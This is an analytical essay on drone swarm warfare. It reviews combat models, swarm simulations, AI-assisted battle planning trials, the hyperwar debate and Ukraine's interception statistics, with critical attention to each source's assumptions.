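Applying this equation to the 300 and the 950 shows that a little hiding can change the winner. If targets are always available, the 950 win, as under the square law. If each target is available only 1 percent of the time, the 300 win with about 63 left. The excellent aircraft then nearly always have a target because they face so many opponents, whereas the mediocre ones have a target 95 percent of the time at first and less often as their opponents are shot down. If each target is available 0.1 percent of the time, the 300 win with about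 182 left.

Das and colleagues tested their equations against 500 runs of a detailed simulation that included detection, line of sight and the accuracy of each shot. The attackers lost an average of 8.1 units in the simulation and 7.2 in the equations, while the defenders lost 3.1 in both. Das and colleagues treat the attackers' figures as matching because they use a 1 percent significance level, but the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent. They also estimated the kill rates from the same simulation, so the comparison shows that a simple equation can summarise a complicated model fairly well, but does not show that it can predict a battle.

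### A minimum range

Clark and colleagues found a case where extra units can hardly make up for a shortfall in quality, although under Lanchester's laws enough of them always can. Once the defenders' weapon range fell below a threshold, the effective number of attackers rose steeply, regardless of the attackers' own range.

The size of the increase is unclear, because they give it as 10 to 100 times in one place and 100 to 1,000 times in another. When the defenders' range is 0.6 times the attackers' and both sides fire equally fast, 50 attackers require about 170 defenders. A tenfold increase would bring that to 1,700, and a hundredfold increase to 17,000. These figures are extrapolations, because no simulated battle had more than 400 defenders. They still suggest that a force of very short-ranged defenders would fail at almost any realistic size.

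The cause is probably that attackers stay six units away from defenders. At that distance, a weapon with a range of 3 achieves about 5 percent of its maximum kill rate, and one with a range of 1.5 achieves less than 0.01 percent, so doubling the number of defenders with such weapons adds very few kills. Clark and colleagues did not vary the avoidance distance, so they could not confirm this explanation.

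The avoidance rule also gave the attackers an advantage when the drones were otherwise identical. In a sample battle of 40 against 40, with equal firing rates and ranges, the attackers spread out and flew around the defenders, who turned to chase them. The attackers destroyed all 40 defenders and then the base. Under the square law, two such forces would have destroyed each other.

A single rule of motion therefore decided a battle between equal numbers of equally armed drones. This may be partly because the defenders' own rule was poor, since it sent them towards the centre of a swarm that was parting around them. A force can change its software quickly, so even a large advantage of this kind could disappear by the next battle.

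### Critical force size and ghost herding

In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026) had a computer search for the flight paths that gave the defended unit the best chance of survival, whereas Clark's defenders followed one fixed rule. In one case, 25 defenders with longer-ranged weapons and twice the rate of fire faced 100 attackers. When the defenders stayed where they were, some attackers got through and destroyed the unit. The same 25 defenders protected it much better when they flew the optimised paths.

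Searching for the best paths is difficult if drones are destroyed at random during the search, because each loss changes the rest of the battle. Walton and colleagues therefore replaced random losses with survival probabilities. In the simplest version, a defender's probability of survival falls during the battle, but the attackers keep avoiding it as if it were certainly intact. The search then settles on plans in which defenders that have almost certainly been destroyed keep pushing the attacking swarm away from its target. The researchers call this error "ghost herding".

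They corrected it in two ways. One version scales a defender's influence on the attackers by its chance of being alive, and the other removes that influence once the chance falls below 50 percent. They compared all three versions in a battle between 2,066 attackers and 200 defenders with identical weapons, then flew the resulting paths in 200 simulated battles in which drones died at random. Both corrected versions came close to the results of the random battles, while the uncorrected version greatly overestimated the defended unit's chance of survival. By the square law, 200 defenders would destroy only about ten of 2,066 equal attackers before being wiped out.

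Walton and colleagues then asked how many defenders would be enough against 50 attackers, and searched for the best paths again for every number from 1 to 70. The unit's chance of survival did not rise steadily with the number of defenders. It stayed near zero and then climbed abruptly to near certainty. They call the smallest number that reduces the chance of destruction to almost nothing the critical defender count:

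| Version | Attackers have 10% more range | Defenders have 10% more range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ghost herding | 21 | 21 |
| Influence weakens with chance of survival | 52 | 37 |
| Influence ends below 50% chance of survival | 65 | 30 |

The ghost-herding version gives 21 defenders whichever side has the better weapons, so its result has little to do with fighting. When the attackers have the longer range, a planner who relied on it would send fewer than half the drones that either corrected version requires. In both corrected versions a small advantage in range offsets many drones, but the number differs between them. The random battles do not show which number is right, because the researchers ran them only with numbers of defenders that were clearly too small or clearly large enough under both versions.

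Clark's formula requires 83 defenders against 50 attackers with the same weapons. The lower counts in the table may be partly due to better flying, but they also come from a different weapons formula and a different measure of success, so they do not show the effect of flying alone.

A sharp threshold makes it risky to skimp on defenders. If 52 defenders are just enough, the 52nd may be worth far more than the 30th, and a 53rd almost nothing. An error in estimating the enemy's numbers or range also matters much more than it would under Lanchester's equations, because a defence that is slightly too small may fail completely.

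Herding works only if attackers try to avoid defenders, and *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relies on this behaviour. In its simulations, defenders learned to form a ring around an attacking swarm and guide it, and they succeeded with dozens of drones on each side. Attackers that flew straight at their target despite losses would probably be much harder to guide.

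### Sharing out targets and information

Both swarms in Clark's main scenario fire at the nearest enemy, which is a poor way to divide targets when each defender can be used only once. In *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Allen (2026) simulated 8 to 12 intruders against 10 to 16 faster interceptor drones. There were always at least as many interceptors as intruders, and each interceptor destroyed itself along with its target.

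When every interceptor chased the nearest intruder, the defence stopped 80 percent of evasive intruders on average, but it stopped all of them in only 14.6 percent of battles. That is close to the 11 percent expected if each of ten intruders had an independent 80 percent chance of being stopped. A central controller that tried to cover every intruder before sending a second interceptor after any of them raised the success rate to 94.6 percent.

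Allen's third method planned each move as if the intruders would choose their best response. It succeeded in 96.8 percent of battles. The improvement over simple coverage was small but very probably real, because both methods faced the same randomly generated battles. Nearly all the benefit came from not sending several interceptors after the same intruder.

Two assumptions behind these results favour the defence. The controller knew the position and heading of every drone, while the intruders could not see the interceptors and dodged on a schedule fixed before the battle. A real controller would sometimes lose track of an intruder, and an intruder that could see its pursuer would time its dodges better. Coordination might then help less, though the nearest-target rule would also perform worse.

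Clark and colleagues studied a similar chase in which the attackers scattered, never fired back and could not escape. The defenders assigned targets centrally and flew towards each target's predicted position. The effective size of the defending swarm rose with its numbers to the power 1.5, so doubling the number of defenders multiplied it by about 2.8. In one example, optimising the flight paths allowed five defenders to do the job of ten. Preliminary results suggest that eight times as many attackers would require four times as many defenders with the ordinary method, but only twice as many with optimised paths. The researchers warn that this optimisation may be too slow to run during a real engagement.

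Another of their scenarios tested the value of communication in a search mission with no combat. Between 4 and 20 underwater vehicles each searched one strip of an area, and some were lost at random. If a vehicle could not communicate, everything it had found was lost with it. If it could exchange data with a neighbour when they passed close to each other, the neighbour could carry the results home, and the survivors could take over the missing vehicle's strip.

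The effective size of the search force is:

N_eff = (V × R_s × N)/(λ × A)

In this formula, V is the vehicles' speed, R_s their sensing range, N their number, λ the rate at which each is lost and A the area to be searched. For vehicles that communicate, N − 1 replaces N, presumably because a lone vehicle has no other vehicle to communicate with. Vehicles without communication needed about three times the effective size of communicating vehicles to cover 20 percent of the area, and about ten times to cover 80 percent. Communicating vehicles covered nearly the whole area at an effective size of about 1, while the others needed one above 10.

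In this scenario, a short-range data link helped as much as a tenfold increase in numbers. The simulated link was instant, never failed and was never jammed, so the tenfold figure is probably too high for real combat. But the benefit grew as the task became more demanding, which suggests that a force expecting heavy losses should value communication more.

### Tactics that drones learn

In most of these simulations, people wrote the drones' rules. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries different actions in simulated battles and gradually adjusts its behaviour to raise its score. In an early example, *Model-Based Stochastic Search for Large Scale Optimization of Multi-Agent UAV Swarms* (2018), 50 fixed-wing aircraft learned to attack a base guarded by 20 quadcopters. They earned 10 points for each enemy destroyed and 50 for each collision with the base. In a second task, two teams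 learned simultaneously to defeat each other.

Researchers now commonly train the whole swarm together but let each drone act alone in combat. *A cognitive synergetic hierarchical framework for UAV swarm combat via speculative inference* explains that a central evaluator sees the entire battle during training, while each drone relies on its own observations in the fight. Such a swarm needs less communication in combat, but it may respond badly to an enemy whose tactics differ from those it met in training.

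Simple tactics can outperform learned ones. In *UC-PSRO*, Jiang (2026) trained 25 drones to reach an objective protected by six air defences, three of them mobile. A hand-written rule that steered drones towards the objective and away from threats succeeded every time. The best learned tactics succeeded in 35 to 62 percent of battles, depending on how much communication the drones lost, and in 71 to 89 percent in a repeat of the experiment. Swarms that also trained against an adapting opponent and had to follow changing instructions almost never succeeded. The best learned tactics worked better as communication got worse, and Jiang has no firm explanation for why.

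This preprint comes from a small company that trained its drones on one consumer graphics card, so it is weak evidence about what a well-funded military programme could achieve. It is more useful for showing what can go wrong. At first, every learned swarm failed completely. The score penalised drones for coming near the defences and rewarded them too little for approaching the objective, and their inputs did not include the objective's location. They learned to hover at a safe distance, which, as with ghost herding, was a good solution to a badly specified problem.

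*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that trained aircraft did better in larger teams, and suggests that losing one aircraft out of two is much more damaging than losing one out of five. Lanchester's equations have no such effect, because they leave out chance. In a real fight between two aircraft a side, one lucky shot could defeat the better team. With hundreds a side, luck would mostly average out, so the stronger force should win more reliably, whether its strength comes from numbers or from quality.

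### Invented weapons and perfect sensors

The swarm battles above used assumed rather than measured kill rates, ranges and avoidance distances. Clark and colleagues say that their formulas apply only to the models they studied. The figures of 83 and 99 defenders are therefore not estimates for any real drone. Comparisons within one model, such as the effect of doubling the rate of fire, are more informative, though a different rule of motion could change those too.

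Perfect information is another common assumption. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) notes that studies of learned swarm combat often assume that all drones are of the same kind and can observe everything. Results under these assumptions can look extremely good. In *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026), defenders intercepted 99.9 percent of attackers over 5,000 runs of the version without uncertainty. That version counted an attacker as intercepted if it came within a set distance of a defender, but a real interceptor could reach that distance and still miss.

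Uncertain sensing may hurt one side more than the other. By Das's equation, a large force is easier to find than a small one, so poor sensors would tend to help the smaller side. But a large force can watch more of the sky, and if its drones share what they see, it may find the smaller force first. None of these simulations tests both effects together.

Experiments with real aircraft can correct some of these assumptions by showing whether drones turn, sense and communicate as the model requires. But Walton and colleagues point out that if software decides at random which aircraft count as destroyed, the losses still come from the model's assumptions. Measuring real kill rates would require weapons tests or records of combat between drones.

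## Command speed: models, trials and exercises

Real forces need fast command to approach the coordination that Lanchester's equations and most of the simulations assume. Speed could decide a fight between drone forces by allowing more engagements per minute, delivering the first effective salvo, allocating fire better, or letting each person direct more drones. If an improvement only multiplies quality, larger numbers can outweigh it under the square law, but they may not if the improvement changes the form of the fight.

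### More engagements per minute

An aircraft that needs less time to choose and attack each target has a higher kill rate. This speed multiplies only quality, so under the square law, doubling the rate of engagement has the same effect as adding only 41 percent more aircraft. But the 300 excellent aircraft come so close to matching the 950 mediocre ones that they would win if they engaged targets 12 percent faster.

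Faster decisions shorten only one part of an engagement, which also includes finding the target, flying to it and waiting for the weapon to arrive. Suppose the whole cycle takes ten minutes and the decision takes one of them. Software that decided instantly would allow 11 percent more engagements, just short of what the 300 need. If the decision took five of the ten minutes, the same software would double the number of engagements.

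### The first effective salvo

A smaller force can beat a larger one by attacking before the enemy can reply. In the salvo models, seven launchers that fired first destroyed ten without loss, and one unanswered salvo let the force of 300 beat the force of 950.

A force can land an unanswered salvo through faster command alone only if its lead in decision time is longer than its weapons' flight time. Suppose two forces detect each other at the same moment, and Green takes one minute to decide while Red takes 19. If Green's weapons take five minutes to arrive, they hit at minute six, before Red launches. If they take 20 minutes, they hit at minute 21, when Red's weapons are already in the air. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers 54 km in Green's 18-minute lead.

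This limits how much one automated force can gain by deciding faster than another. If Green decides in one second and Red in ten, Green is still ten times as fast, but its lead is only nine seconds, and the same drone flies 450 metres in that time. At longer distances, a sensor that found the enemy a minute earlier would help much more than faster software.

### Allocating fire

Suppose a force fires 100 shots at 100 targets, and each shot destroys its target. If each shooter picks a target at random, the chance that no shooter picks a given target is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The force therefore destroys about 63 targets and wastes the other 37 shots. If the shooters coordinate, they destroy all 100.

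| Shots at 100 targets | Destroyed, random fire | Destroyed, coordinated fire | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 39.5 | 50 | 27% |
| 100 | 63.4 | 100 | 58% |
| 200 | 86.6 | 100 | 15% |
| 300 | 95.1 | 100 | 5% |

Coordination helps most when shots and targets are about equal in number. With few shots, two shooters rarely pick the same target, and with very many shots, even random fire hits nearly everything. Unreliable weapons also reduce the gain. If each shot has a 50 percent chance of working, 100 shots have about the same effect as 50 reliable ones, and coordination adds 27 percent instead of 58.

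Better allocation therefore multiplies quality by at most about 1.58 in a single round of fire. Under the square law, an opponent with 26 percent more units would cancel that maximum gain. Better allocation can still reverse a close fight. In the simultaneous salvos between the 300 and the 950, both sides allocated their fire perfectly, and the 950 won with about 229 left. If both sides fire at random, the 950 win with about 185 left. If only the 300 coordinate their fire, they win with about 42 left.

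Coordination of this kind may not need advanced AI. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* finds that AI typically does worse than conventional operations research on well-defined optimisation problems, though it can adapt better when the situation changes. Matching shooters to a known list of targets is a well-defined problem, but keeping the list accurate is harder. *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) describes a NATO event in Latvia where a thermal camera tracked a mock Shahed that went on gliding after its interception. Software that classified such a target as a live threat might waste a second interceptor on it.

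### Directing more drones per person

Armies usually group three to five units under each commander. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre attributes this to the limits of human attention and notes that most sports teams and infantry squads are also small. If everyone in a hierarchy directs five subordinates, a commander needs five levels to reach 950 drones. With a delay of 30 seconds at each level, an order takes two and a half minutes to arrive, whereas software could send it to every drone at once.

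Faster command helps more by increasing the number of aircraft a force can use at once. Suppose the side with 950 aircraft has only enough operators for 475. It then has to fight in two waves and loses to the side with 300. If each operator can direct two aircraft, all 950 can fight together and win. This raises numbers rather than quality, so its effect on fighting strength is squared. It helps most when a force has more drones than its operators can direct, which is more likely for a force that relies on mass.

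### Live swarms

On 27 August 2015, the Naval Postgraduate School in California flew 50 autonomous drones at once. Gulosh (2018), in *Employment of Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Drone Swarms to Enhance Ground Combat*, took this as proof that people could now launch and control drones in large numbers. Two larger swarms soon followed, and like the first, they faced no opponent. The US military released 103 small Perdix drones from fighter jets in October 2016, and a Chinese state electronics company flew 119 fixed-wing drones in 2017.

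Gulosh, a US Marine, later simulated 30,000 missions in which an infantry company used a swarm for reconnaissance. With the swarm, the company found and engaged on average twice as many enemy fighters as with its usual drone. Swarms with a hierarchy of control reduced American casualties by up to half, while those without one could use simpler sensors because their members' views overlapped. Because the comparison was with the company's usual drone, it does not separate the benefit of coordination from that of having more drones.

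In April 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the Service Academies Swarm Challenge at Camp Roberts in California. Teams from the US Army, Navy and Air Force academies flew swarms of up to 25 drones against each other and scored simulated hits. The contest was a live counterpart to the simulated battle of 40 against 40, in which a rule of motion decided the result. Every team had the same limit on numbers, so the contest tested tactics and reliability but not the value of extra drones.

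DARPA's OFFSET programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to develop swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for use in cities. In its last field experiment, at Fort Campbell, Raytheon reported that one operator directed 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. In Ukraine, Bondar and Mande report that a typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people. Much of this difference is due to the task, since nobody at Fort Campbell had to steer through real jamming or approve a real attack.

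More recent trials in Europe have involved fewer drones. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video of ten quadcopters relaying images from above snowy forests. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports that the French company Thales has begun flying a system that lets one operator control several cooperating drones. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports a similar demonstration by an Israeli manufacturer. Flying 50 drones at once has been possible for more than a decade, so the harder problem is probably getting a group to do useful military work while an enemy interferes.

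There is little public evidence about Chinese exercises. RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies integration as the key to China's goal of "intelligentised" warfare. This is useful evidence of what China's military wants, but it doesn't show how well its swarms perform.

### AI pilots

In DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials of August 2020, software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gun duels. The software knew its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to estimate from its sensors. Five duels are also a small sample. A program with only a 55 percent chance of winning each one would win all five about one time in 20.

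In 2023, AI software flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in close-range manoeuvres against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. DARPA did not say which aircraft won. The tests showed that software could fly such manoeuvres safely in a real fighter. But each test had only one aircraft on each side, so the tests provide no evidence of how well AI pilots would do when outnumbered.

### Planning at machine speed

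The best-documented trials of command speed, the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), concern planning. In each round, companies and Air Force programmers have two weeks to build software for one part of battle management, then military operators try it in a simulated scenario.

The first round of DASH took place in Las Vegas in April 2025 with American and Canadian operators, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) covers the first two rounds, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's account of the third. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes MASH, a larger experiment in May 2026 in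 which the Air Force chained three kinds of tool together.

| Experiment | People alone | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1 | Not given | About seven times as fast, with no more mistakes |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, some of them unworkable |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |
| MASH | 1 tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 taskings in the same time |

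Breaking Defense calculates that the software in DASH 2 was 400 times as fast, measured in plans per second. But a commander can usually carry out only one plan for a given problem. The time needed to produce a set of options fell by a factor of 120.

Accounts of the quality of those plans differ. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as people, while Major General Robert Claude told reporters that its plans were not necessarily viable. Both could be true, since people also make plans that would fail. The software's errors were subtle; in one example from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, it proposed infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather.

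Checking for such errors uses up much of the time saved. In one case in DASH 2, about 70 percent of the software's recommendations were valid before a possible adjustment. If an expert needed two minutes to check each plan, finding a valid one would take about three minutes on average. People needed 16 minutes, so the whole process would be five times as fast instead of 120 times. Extra options add to the checking time. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the options for one problem.

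The MASH result is probably closer to the speed-up a headquarters could expect, because it covers a longer chain of work. But it is one officer's estimate, and the Air Force was still analysing its data. A Royal Australian Air Force note on one of the DASH rounds reports even smaller gains, with operators handling twice as many problems and producing three times as many solutions.

The 97 percent in DASH 3 needs similar caution because it is the best tool's result, while the 48 percent describes typical human performance. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, add that the company behind that tool had cleaned and organised the data beforehand. Staff also had to add weather effects by hand because the simulation did not fully include them. One operator described some of the results as "80% solutions" that people still had to finish.

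These experiments measured how quickly people and software made plans and how good the plans were, but not whether the faster side would win a battle. They are strong evidence that planning can become much faster, and much weaker evidence that faster planning would decide a fight between drone forces.

### The hyperwar thesis

Some strategists expect machine speed to dominate warfare. The retired US general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain call this "hyperwar". Chen Hanghui, of the Chinese army's command college, has described a "singularity" at which people can no longer follow the battle and must leave most decisions to machines.

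In Scharre's scenario, armies automate where shooting a split second before the enemy greatly improves survival, because machines react faster than people. Swarms would then have more independently moving attackers than human defenders could track, so rival armies might have to automate too. As the pace rose, people would lose control of individual actions and perhaps eventually of the whole war. Scharre considered this unlikely in the near or medium term and thought battlefield-wide swarming was probably decades away, if it came at all.

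That timetable may prove too slow. According to Richards and Arrington, in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a system that turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds, though people still select the targets. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence could make war faster than human thought. Success would then depend heavily on how well commanders had expressed their intent beforehand.

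If both sides reach machine speed, neither necessarily gains an advantage. Scharre's own comparison with the First World War illustrates this. A soldier advancing over open ground faced about two shots on average in Napoleon's time, but could face 200 by 1916. Both sides had this firepower, and the result was years of deadlock. Command speed could likewise be decisive for the side that gets it first, but much less valuable once the opponent catches up.

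A study of AI-assisted military staffs, reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025), compared smaller staffs with larger ones and counted how many viable options they generated. Its phrase "tempo beats mass" seems to support the hyperwar thesis, but the study did not test a fast drone force against a large one.

The 2026 war with Iran provides some evidence from combat. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the speed and volume of the American strikes would have been almost impossible without AI. But Arquilla (2026) judges in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed against Iran even with AI's help. If both are right, AI let the United States strike much faster without giving it a decisive advantage.

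### RAND's case for information

Burdette and colleagues at RAND reach a different conclusion from the hyperwar theorists. They favour mission command, in which senior commanders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. ScienceBlog reports that they expect neither a single AI commanding everything nor swarms deciding everything themselves, because command depends more on information than on the capacity to think. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other does not, and AI improves decisions at both levels without removing that difference.

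Suppose a headquarters receives a report every five minutes and takes one minute to decide. When it acts, its information is on average three and a half minutes old. If software makes the decision in one second, 60 times as fast, the average age falls by only 28 percent, to about two and a half minutes.

The allocation example shows why a mixture of central and local command can work well. Suppose jamming splits the 100 shooters into ten groups of ten, and shooters can coordinate only within their own group. Each group has a 90 percent chance of not attacking a given target, so the chance that no group attacks it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. The force destroys about 65 targets, hardly more than the 63 it would destroy with no coordination. If a commander had assigned each group its own sector of ten targets before the links failed, the force would destroy all 100.

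That plan works only if the information behind it is right. If all 100 targets have moved into five of the ten sectors, half the shooters find nothing, and the force destroys only 50 of them. A faster planner at headquarters could not prevent this unless it had information about the move. The groups at the front would have that information, but they could not send it outside their own group.

RAND's argument is strongest for a large, dispersed battle in which reports arrive late or not at all. In a close fight, each drone's own sensors constantly provide new information, so the speed of its software may well be the limit. The hyperwar thesis is therefore more plausible for a short-range duel than for the command of a campaign. *Fighting with Data* (US Army War College Press, 2026) argues that AI in headquarters not only speeds up existing decisions but also changes how people and machines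 divide the thinking.

### Jamming and lost links

The more a drone force depends on its links, the more jamming can hurt it. In the allocation example, if every link is cut, drones that can attack by themselves still destroy 63 targets, down from 100 because they can no longer coordinate. Drones that each need an operator's signal to attack destroy none.

Many drones still depend on such a signal. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a constant contest in Ukraine between jammers and drone operators looking for brief gaps in the jamming. *US Marine Corps tests using helicopter as mobile drone command center* (Sampson, 2026) reports a May 2026 trial in which Marines launched a small drone from the ground and passed control to operators in a helicopter miles away. This gives commanders more choice about where to put the operator, but the drone still depends on its radio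 link.

Centralised command is also vulnerable to attack. An older RAND report warned that the US Air Force runs its air campaigns from centres that are large, fixed targets close to the fighting. Smaller staffs with AI tools could disperse more easily, but Richards and Arrington warn that removing too many people removes the spare capacity that helps a headquarters survive broken links or the loss of a key officer. The think tank CNAS (2021) recommended that US forces stop trying to regain information dominance and aim to fight better than their opponents when everyone's information is poor. By that standard, a slower network may be more useful than a faster one if only the slower one keeps working under attack.

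### Human authorisation and fast mistakes

If a person must approve every attack, the time needed for approval can limit the rate of attack however fast the software is. If each approval takes ten seconds, one person can approve six attacks a minute, so a force of 300 aircraft that each attack once a minute needs 50 people to approve its attacks. Halving the approval time would double the number of attacks each person could handle but leave less time to notice a mistake.

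Commanders could avoid the bottleneck by approving a whole plan, or a type of target within an area, instead of each attack. This would let the force fight at machine speed, but nobody would check the individual targets. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) argues that the willingness to say no has replaced time as the scarcest resource in a headquarters. Claude, the general who discussed DASH 2, likewise expected people to keep checking plans and making the decisions for the foreseeable future.

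Errors also accumulate when software carries out successive steps. MASH linked tools that identified objects, matched weapons to them and proposed plans. If three such tools were each right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the whole chain would be right 73 percent of the time, or 91 percent if each tool were right 97 percent of the time. Military Strategy Magazine raises this concern about AI staffs that perform series of tasks autonomously, citing experiments in which language models calculated unreliably and reasoned poorly about geography. Newer models may do much better, but even small error rates add up over long chains.

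Errors that share a cause could do more damage than independent ones. Suppose human planners choose the wrong weapon 10% of the time, each for a different reason, while software does so only 5% of the time. If the software fails only in a certain kind of fog, it may choose wrongly for every target on a day with that fog, and 300 aircraft could act on the error before anyone noticed.

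## The drone war over Ukraine

Russia sends one-way drones towards Ukrainian cities nearly every night, and Ukraine uses interceptor drones, among other defences, to stop them. In September and October 2022 Ukraine shot down about 220 Shaheds. In October 2026 alone it destroyed more than 8,000 drones and missiles, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. This is the largest contest of drones against drones so far, and both sides have changed their drones repeatedly during it.

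The Russian drones fly at targets on the ground and do not fight the interceptors, so the contest is more like a salvo against a defence than a battle between 300 aircraft and 950. It is good evidence about what gets drones past a defence, but weak evidence about which of two fleets of reusable aircraft would shoot down the other.

### What the counts measure

Ukraine's armed forces publish how many long-range drones Russia launched and how many they shot down or jammed. Outsiders cannot check these numbers, and they sometimes conflict. *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (Myronyshena, 2026) reports the Ukrainian prime minister's figure of about 530 jet-powered drones for August, while *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August* (Mykhailenko, 2026) gives 2,800. The lower figure cannot cover the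 whole month, because Ukraine claimed to have shot down 1,460 jet-powered drones in August.

Another example comes from Yurii Ihnat, the Air Force spokesman. According to *Russia Has Quintupled Use of Jet-Powered Drones Against Ukraine* (Pryhodko, 2026), he said on 31 August that Russia had launched more than 1,500 drones in four days, about 800 of them jets, and that air defence was about 90 percent effective overall. If the 90 percent referred to those four days, Ukraine must have stopped at least 81 percent of the jets, even if every drone that got through was a jet. Yet Mykhailenko reports that Ihnat estimated the rate for jets at around 60 percent.

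Counting decoys makes the defence look better than it is. For October, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Neutralizes Nearly 5,000 Russian Shahed Drones in October, General Staff Says* (2026) gives 4,859 Shaheds destroyed out of 6,473, or 75 percent. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet drones and 4,455 slower drones, including Gerberas and Parodiyas, which serve mostly as decoys. Subtracting the Shaheds from the combined total leaves about 2,280 Gerberas and Parodiyas. If Ukraine stopped every decoy that Russia launched, counting them would raise the overall interception rate from 75 to 82 percent. Decoys made up 38 percent of launches in November 2025, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI*, so a change in the proportion of decoys can change the monthly rate even if the defence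 performs the same.

Interceptor drones are also used alongside other weapons. RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026), by the airpower analyst Justin Bronk, credits most kills of propeller-driven drones to deep belts of cheap short-range defences, including machine guns, anti-aircraft guns, shoulder-fired missiles and interceptor drones. Ukraine's F-16 fighters had destroyed well over 2,500 more by the summer of 2026. None of these sources gives the share of kills made by interceptor drones alone.

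People still direct most of this fighting. *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how radars pass tracks to command posts, which send orders to each crew. The drone's reported position is often slightly off, so the crew has to find it themselves, and the gunner judges how far ahead of it to fire.

### Interceptor drones in the spring

Ukraine's defences stopped 98 percent of long-range drones in February 2025, but only 80 percent in October and 81 percent in December, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's "counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%*. Russia launched 5,131 drones in December by Anokhin's count, so about 975 got past the defences.

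In March, 671 drones got through, and in April 722 did, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reported. Most of the drones that got through in April did damage, since Russia hit 595 targets that month. In June, Russia launched 5,744 drones and Ukraine stopped 90.1 percent of them, so about 570 got through (Welsch, 2026, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*). Russia launched 12 percent more drones in June than in December, but 42 percent fewer got through.

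Interceptor drones were probably a large part of the reason. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, say that Ukraine proved them in combat in 2025 but began using them at scale only in 2026. Interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55 percent from February to March, and by May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types. In the week of 11 to 17 May, Russia launched about 2,500 long-range drones, or more than 350 a day, and the interceptors still shot them down at a high rate. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is now losing 95% of its Shaheds to Ukrainian interception*, Ukraine stopped 95 percent of Shaheds that month.

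The design was not new, so the improvement came mostly from having more interceptors, with the crews and radars to use them. Better weather may also have helped, because clouds hide drones from the crews' thermal cameras.

Russian launches then fell, from about 7,500 in May to 4,861 in July. Harasym and colleagues see this as a sign that Ukraine had gained the upper hand. Welsch thinks the main cause was that Russian factories were switching from propeller-driven drones to jets. They could both be right if Russia switched because Ukraine was shooting down so many of the old drones, as Ihnat believes. In that case, the interceptors destroyed Shaheds and also gave Russia less reason to build them.

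Russia also began to use more of its older drones near the front line, where they cross fewer defences. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* had reported the effect of distance a year earlier. In the largest raids of June and July 2025, sometimes only around 3 percent of drones hit their targets. The share rose in August, when Russia concentrated on places close to the front or the border. The amount of defended territory a drone had to cross seems to have mattered more than the number of drones flying with it.

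### Jet-powered drones in the summer

Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June, 1,500 in July and 2,800 in August. Propeller-driven drones still outnumbered them overall in August, but jets made up up to two-thirds of the drones in some attacks, according to *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026).

The jets were too fast for most of Ukraine's interceptors. Ihnat said the interceptors flew at about 300 km/h, while some of the jets reached 600 km/h and flew at an altitude of around 5 km. If radar detects a Shahed 30 km before its closest point to an interceptor crew, the Shahed takes ten minutes to cover that distance at 180 km/h, and the interceptor can fly 50 km in that time. A jet at 600 km/h takes three minutes, so the interceptor can fly only 15 km, and it also has to climb. Each crew therefore covers less than a third of the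 width it covered before, and its interceptors can't catch a jet that has already passed. Mobile defenders did so well in the West Point model because they could stay with the swarm, but Russia's jets were too fast for most interceptors to do this.

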